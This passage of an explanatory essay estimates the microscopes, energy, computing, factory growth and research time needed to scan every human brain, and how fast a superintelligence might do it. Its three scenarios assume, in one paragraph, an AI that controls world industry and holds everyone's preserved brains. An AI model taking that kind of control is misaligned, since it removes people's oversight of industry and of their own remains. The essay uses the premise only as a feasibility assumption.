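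| Voxel width | 20 nm | Zanichelli and colleagues | 10 nm | 8 times as many microscopes and images, and 8 times the energy and computing |
| Imaging speed | 200 million voxels a second | Zanichelli and colleagues | 830 million, from ZEISS | About a quarter of the microscopes |
| Power per microscope | 10 kilowatts | Guess based on ZEISS | 5 to 20 kilowatts | Half or double the imaging energy |
| Image data | 2 bytes per voxel | Zanichelli and colleagues | 128-fold compression | 128 times less image storage |
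| Wiring record | 1 petabyte | 1.5 × 10^14 synapses at about 42 bits each | 17 petabytes, with positions and 100 proteins per synapse | 17 times more storage |
| Segmentation | 1 million operations per voxel | Size of a typical network | 50 million | 50 times the computing |

Voxel width affects almost every estimate, because the number of voxels rises with the cube of the resolution. Voxels can't be much coarser than 20 nanometres, which is already close to the limit for tracing the thinnest axons. Storage depends far more on what is kept than on anything else, because the raw 10-nanometre images take up 2.4 million times as much space as the wiring. The computing estimate is the least certain. Population and brain volume hardly affect the results.

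Every alternative in the table would still require far more microscopes than human industry could make. Even at the speed ZEISS advertises, the scans would require 5 trillion microscopes, which would take more than 50,000 years to build at the rate the world now builds vehicles.

Scanning a thousand people in ten years would be a very large but perhaps possible project. It would need 2.4 million microscopes, at about 4 million dollars each, or nearly 10 trillion dollars in total. It would use less than 1 percent of the world's electricity. By the lower computing estimate, 1.2 million H100s could segment the images. Compressed 128-fold, those images would fill about a quarter of the world's storage. Scanning everyone would mean doing this 8.3 million times.

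## How much faster could a superintelligent system make it?

A superintelligence could scan everyone sooner by designing better instruments, building more machines and speeding up research. Microscopes a million times as fast as today's seem physically possible, though nobody knows how to build one. The time needed to make enough of them depends mostly on how quickly automated factories can multiply. Depending on the assumptions, scanning everyone would take from about 16 months to 45 years.

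### How far today's microscopes are from their limits

An electron microscope draws far more energy than its beam puts into the sample. Suppose the beam fires 1,000 electrons at each voxel, and each electron carries 1.5 kiloelectronvolts, or 2.4 × 10^-16 joules. One brain has 1.5 × 10^20 voxels at 20 nanometres, so the beam energy comes to

1,000 × 2.4 × 10^-16 joules × 1.5 × 10^20 ≈ 3.6 × 10^7 joules, or 10 kilowatt-hours.

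The beam energy for one brain, about 10 kilowatt-hours, would run a typical European home for about a day. For all 8.3 billion brains, it would be 83 terawatt-hours, slightly less than the world's electricity demand for one day. The estimate of 2.1 terawatt-hours for the whole machine is about 200 million times the beam energy for one brain.

The figure of 1,000 electrons comes from a calculation by Denk and Horstmann (2004), in *Serial Block-Face Scanning Electron Microscopy to Reconstruct Three-Dimensional Tissue Nanostructure*. They assumed that one electron in ten bounces back to the detector, and that the main noise is random variation in how many do. On average, 100 of the 1,000 electrons bounce back, and that count typically varies by 10 (the square root of 100), so the signal-to-noise ratio is 10. They thought a ratio of 10 or less would probably be enough to trace axons in well-stained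 tissue at 20 nanometres.

Real microscopes often use more electrons per pixel. The instrument in *FAST-EM array tomography* has beams of 0.4 nanoamperes and 5 kiloelectronvolts, and spends 2 or 10 microseconds on each pixel. That is 5,000 to 25,000 electrons per pixel, which would raise the beam energy to between 170 and 830 kilowatt-hours per brain. Even the higher figure is less than one two-millionth of the energy the whole machine uses.

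A single beam has much less room for improvement in speed. *Enhanced FIB-SEM systems for large-volume 3D imaging* reports that one instrument could resolve 5.5 nanometres with a 4-nanoampere beam, but had to cut the current to 0.08 nanoamperes to reach 2.7 nanometres. The finer image also needs eight times as many voxels, so scanning the same volume takes 400 times as long. A 4-nanoampere beam delivers 1,000 electrons in 40 nanoseconds, so at 1,000 electrons per voxel it can read 25 million voxels a second. A stronger beam might be sharp enough for 20-nanometre voxels, so the limit is probably somewhat higher.

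Eliminating the pauses to move the stage and refocus would help only a little. *Fast imaging of millimeter-scale areas with beam deflection transmission electron microscopy* cites a large project in which each beam of a 61-beam microscope spent 200 nanoseconds on a pixel, and the microscope averaged 190 million pixels a second. Without those pauses, it would have averaged 305 million.

The big gains would have to come from more beams. Today's largest instruments have 91 beams. An instrument with 8 million, each reading 25 million voxels a second, would run at a million times today's best sustained speed and image a brain in about nine days. Together, its beams would carry only 48 watts.

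### Cutting, staining and tracing

Packing beams together is difficult because each beam's signal must be detected separately. In FAST-EM the signals from neighbouring beams overlap at the detector, and the overlap gets worse at higher electron energies. Transmission and photoemission microscopes avoid the problem by photographing a whole field at once.

Cutting may be harder than imaging. Scanning a brain at 20 nanometres means exposing a fresh surface every 20 nanometres, about 6 hectares in all. For everyone alive, the surfaces would cover nearly 500 million square kilometres, almost the surface area of the Earth. A microscope with 8 million beams would need 800 square centimetres of new surface every second. No diamond knife cuts nearly that fast, so the AI would probably have to mill wide areas with ions. Collins and colleagues consider it promising to combine a broad ion beam, which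 removes the layers, with a multi-beam transmission microscope, which images them.

Electron beams also need a vacuum, because air scatters electrons. Robots could pump the air out from around one batch of samples while the microscope imaged another, so the vacuum would mainly require extra equipment rather than extra time. The beams would deliver about 30 million joules to each kilogram of tissue, 12 times the energy needed to boil away a kilogram of water. That heat would be manageable if the beams were spread out instead of all staying on one small area.

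A superintelligent system couldn't directly speed up the chemistry. Stains and resin have to diffuse into the tissue, and a molecule takes about four times as long to diffuse twice as far. Thinner slabs soak faster, but software then has to reconnect the tissue across more cuts. Preparing a brain would probably still take several weeks, but any number of slabs can soak at once, so preparation would add only weeks to the whole programme, however many brains were scanned.

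Greater intelligence would help most directly with tracing. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) scales up Wellcome's cost estimate for a mouse connectome and gets 20 to 59 trillion dollars for a human one. Human proofreading accounts for more than 97 percent of the mouse budget. An AI that needed no human proofreaders would cut the cost of a human connectome to less than 1.8 trillion dollars. But it would still need about 50,000 microscopes to scan one brain in ten years, by the same paper's estimate.

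Software would also have to become much more efficient. Segmenting everyone's images with today's methods would take about 10^14 years on one H100 GPU, so if microscopes got faster, computing would soon limit the speed of the project. The laws of physics allow more efficient computing too, since electronics use far more energy per bit than thermodynamics requires.

### How fast factories could multiply

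Scanning everyone in ten years with today's microscopes would take 20 trillion of them. Starting from 100,

20 trillion ÷ 100 = 2 × 10^11 ≈ 2^37.5,

so the fleet would have to double about 38 times. How long that takes depends on how quickly an automated economy can reproduce its own machines.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates how fast industry could grow, using US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Today most output goes to consumption, partly because extra factories would have no workers. If robots could do all the work, industry could reinvest nearly everything it made. Binder finds that output could then double about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. Giving up fossil fuels would push the doubling time closer to two years.

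The estimate assumes 2017 production methods and no new inventions, so a superintelligence might do better. The start would still be slow because few of the necessary robots exist. Binder expects overall production to take several years to double for the first time, and electricity generation to take about four.

*AI 2027* uses a simpler argument to reach a doubling time of about a year: a car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than that. Plants and insects can double in weeks, it adds, so very advanced machines might too. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill, of the research organisation Forethought, discuss the case for weekly doublings. They describe three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then runs factories that copy themselves, and finally builds things atom by atom.

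Growth could also speed up as the factories improved. Forethought, quoted in a discussion of *the industrial explosion* on the forum LessWrong, expects the number of robots to double one to five times before their growth rate doubles. The table shows how long the 38 doublings would then take if the acceleration stopped once industry was doubling every month.

| How fast the fleet doubles | Time for 38 doublings |
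|---|---|
| Every two years | 76 years |
| Every year | 38 years |
| Every year at first, with the rate doubling after every five doublings | 11 years |
| Every year at first, with the rate doubling after every doubling | 5 years |
| Every month | 3 years |
| Every week | 9 months |

A commenter in the same discussion thought Forethought had underestimated the minimum doubling time for factories that run on solar panels. Such a factory can't copy itself until its panels have supplied enough energy to make the next set. Today's panels take very roughly a year to do that, so weekly doubling would require panels that take far less energy to make. Doubling that fast is physically possible, since duckweed can double in a few days on sunlight alone.

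Binder also answers the objection that robots might be unable to do some jobs. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold, or about four doublings, before it ran short of workers. Binder adds that there are enough minerals for far larger economies. Both are good replies for an ordinary economic boom, but building 20 trillion microscopes in ten years would take an economy many thousands of times larger than today's, and running them would overheat the Earth.

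Microscopes 1,000 times as fast would save ten doublings and, if each drew the same power, cut the heat by a factor of 1,000.

### Building atom by atom

In 1992 the engineer Eric Drexler described factories full of molecular machines that would hold reactive molecules in exact positions and join them into products. Drexler calculated that such a system could assemble a one-kilogram object in under three hours. If a factory could copy itself that quickly, 38 doublings would take about five days, although limits on energy, raw materials and heat would slow the copying long before the 38th doubling. The same technology might produce instruments with millions of beams, or machines that take a preserved brain apart and record it directly.

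The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that this couldn't work because a chemical reaction involves many atoms in a tiny space, without room for enough mechanical fingers to control them all. He added that the fingers, also made of atoms, would stick to the atoms they were meant to release. Drexler replied that the machines wouldn't need to hold every atom, and that enzymes and ribosomes already build molecules precisely without fingers. Smalley answered that enzymes need water, which rules out many of the strong materials Drexler had in mind.

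Living cells show that some kind of molecular manufacturing is possible, but not that it can be fast, dry and general-purpose. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rates or efficiency that molecular manufacturing systems would eventually reach. Nobody has built one since. A superintelligence might find a design that works, but it would have to build and test the first machine with ordinary laboratory tools.

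### Experiments that take time

Learning the structure-to-function rules requires experiments on living tissue, which may limit how fast the research can go. Human neurons grown from stem cells take one to three months to mature. To find out how a synapse changes over several days, researchers have to stimulate the neurons, wait several days, and then fix and examine them, which they can do only once per sample. Checking that an emulated mouse still has the right memories after a month requires waiting a month to see what the real mouse remembers.

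Suppose a research programme would normally take five years, one of which is unavoidable waiting. Even an AI that thought infinitely fast would make the programme only five times as fast. The same AI could speed up a purely mathematical project far more.

Progress could be faster because much of the waiting can happen in parallel. A million cultures mature in the same three months as one. At 30 to 100 dollars each, a million measurements would cost up to 100 million dollars, which is small compared with the cost of the microscopes. An AI could also choose better experiments than people do, and would waste less time between them.

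Simulation could replace some experiments, and would show every molecule at every moment instead of a single snapshot. But it still takes a lot of computing power. In 2025 Bartol's group reported a detailed simulation of a single dendritic spine, in which ten seconds of activity took about 2,400 processor-hours. Changes in synaptic strength take minutes or hours and involve many more molecules. A million simulations of such changes might occupy 100 million H100s for between four days and just over a year. The simulations would also need accurate measurements of how the molecules behave, so a laboratory would still be necessary.

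Growing and testing neurons would take at least roughly three months, trying the whole procedure on mice another two, and preparing the first human brain several weeks. That makes about six months if everything works the first time. One or two years seems more realistic, because a missing protein label or an error in the rules could require repeating a step.

The best evidence that AI can speed up research comes from AI companies. A small team from METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic, one of the leading developers, for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI probably accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

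The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers. AI research suits automation unusually well because a program can run an experiment and score the result, whereas a robot running a neuroscience experiment may have to wait weeks for the tissue.

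### When an AI might be able to start

Forecasters disagree by decades about when AI will be capable enough. The METR findings led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) to forecast much earlier dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. In November 2026 they all thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects similar reactions and those of many sceptics.

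The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. The institute asked when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, had a median of 2047.

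The panel answered in April and May, months before METR published its findings, and its forecasts were already somewhat cautious. The median expert expected AI to reach a task length of 3.4 hours on one METR benchmark by the end of 2026, but a model reached 3.1 hours while the survey was still open. Relying on the 2050 date alone would be a mistake, but the forecasts of earlier dates depend heavily on one recent acceleration continuing.

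### Three scenarios

The following scenarios combine instruments, factories and research. In each, the AI controls industry from the start and has everyone's brains in storage, so it doesn't have to finish before they decay. It scans at 20 nanometres with machines that draw 10 kilowatts each, and cutting and computing improve as much as imaging. Today's car factories, converted to make microscopes, produce 700,000 in the first year. This figure is the world's annual output of 90 million vehicles divided by about 130, because one microscope costs as much as about 130 cars today.

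| | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research before mass production | 5 years | 2 years | 1 year |
| Speed of each microscope compared with today's | 100 times | 10,000 times | 1 million times |
| Beams needed for that speed | 800 | 80,000 | 8 million |
| Industry doubles every | 2 years | 6 months | week |
| Time to build the machines and scan everyone | 40 years | 8 years | 4 months |
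| Total | 45 years | 10 years | 16 months |
| Finished if the AI starts in 2028 | 2073 | 2038 | 2029 |
| Finished if the AI starts in 2050 | 2095 | 2060 | 2051 |

The slow scenario takes decades even though its microscopes are 100 times as fast as today's. After about 33 years, the AI would have 200 billion of them, which would release about 4 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface. The table assumes that the AI then stops adding microscopes and takes another seven years to finish.

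The middle scenario takes 10 years. Its microscopes would still use about 20,000 times the energy in their beams, so they are far from the physical limit. The scenario's weaker assumption is that industry doubles every six months, at least twice as fast as Binder calculates for existing production methods. If industry doubled once a year instead, the scenario would take 16 years.

In the fast scenario the scanning takes months, but the assumptions are far more speculative. Weekly doubling probably requires something like molecular manufacturing, and a year may not be enough to invent it. Much faster microscopes could make such rapid growth unnecessary, though. If a millionfold-faster microscope took no more work to make than a car, factories could make 90 million a year without expanding, and scanning everyone would take about two years.

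In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives in December 2027 and robots are scanning brains in mid-2030. Fitting 38 doublings into those two and a half years would require one every three and a half weeks, whereas the story's robot economy takes somewhat under a year to double in 2028. Robots could therefore begin scanning on schedule, but to finish soon afterwards they would need microscopes close to those in the fast scenario. The story gives no finishing date and mentions the completed archive only after describing the solar system in 2035. A finish in 2035 would allow about seven years from the arrival of superintelligence, somewhat less than the middle scenario needs.

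So far, AI progress has been slower than in the story by some measures and faster by others. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. By November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up AI research by as much as the story had predicted it would five months later. Neither comparison covers how fast robots can build factories, which accounts for most of the difference between the slow and fast scenarios.
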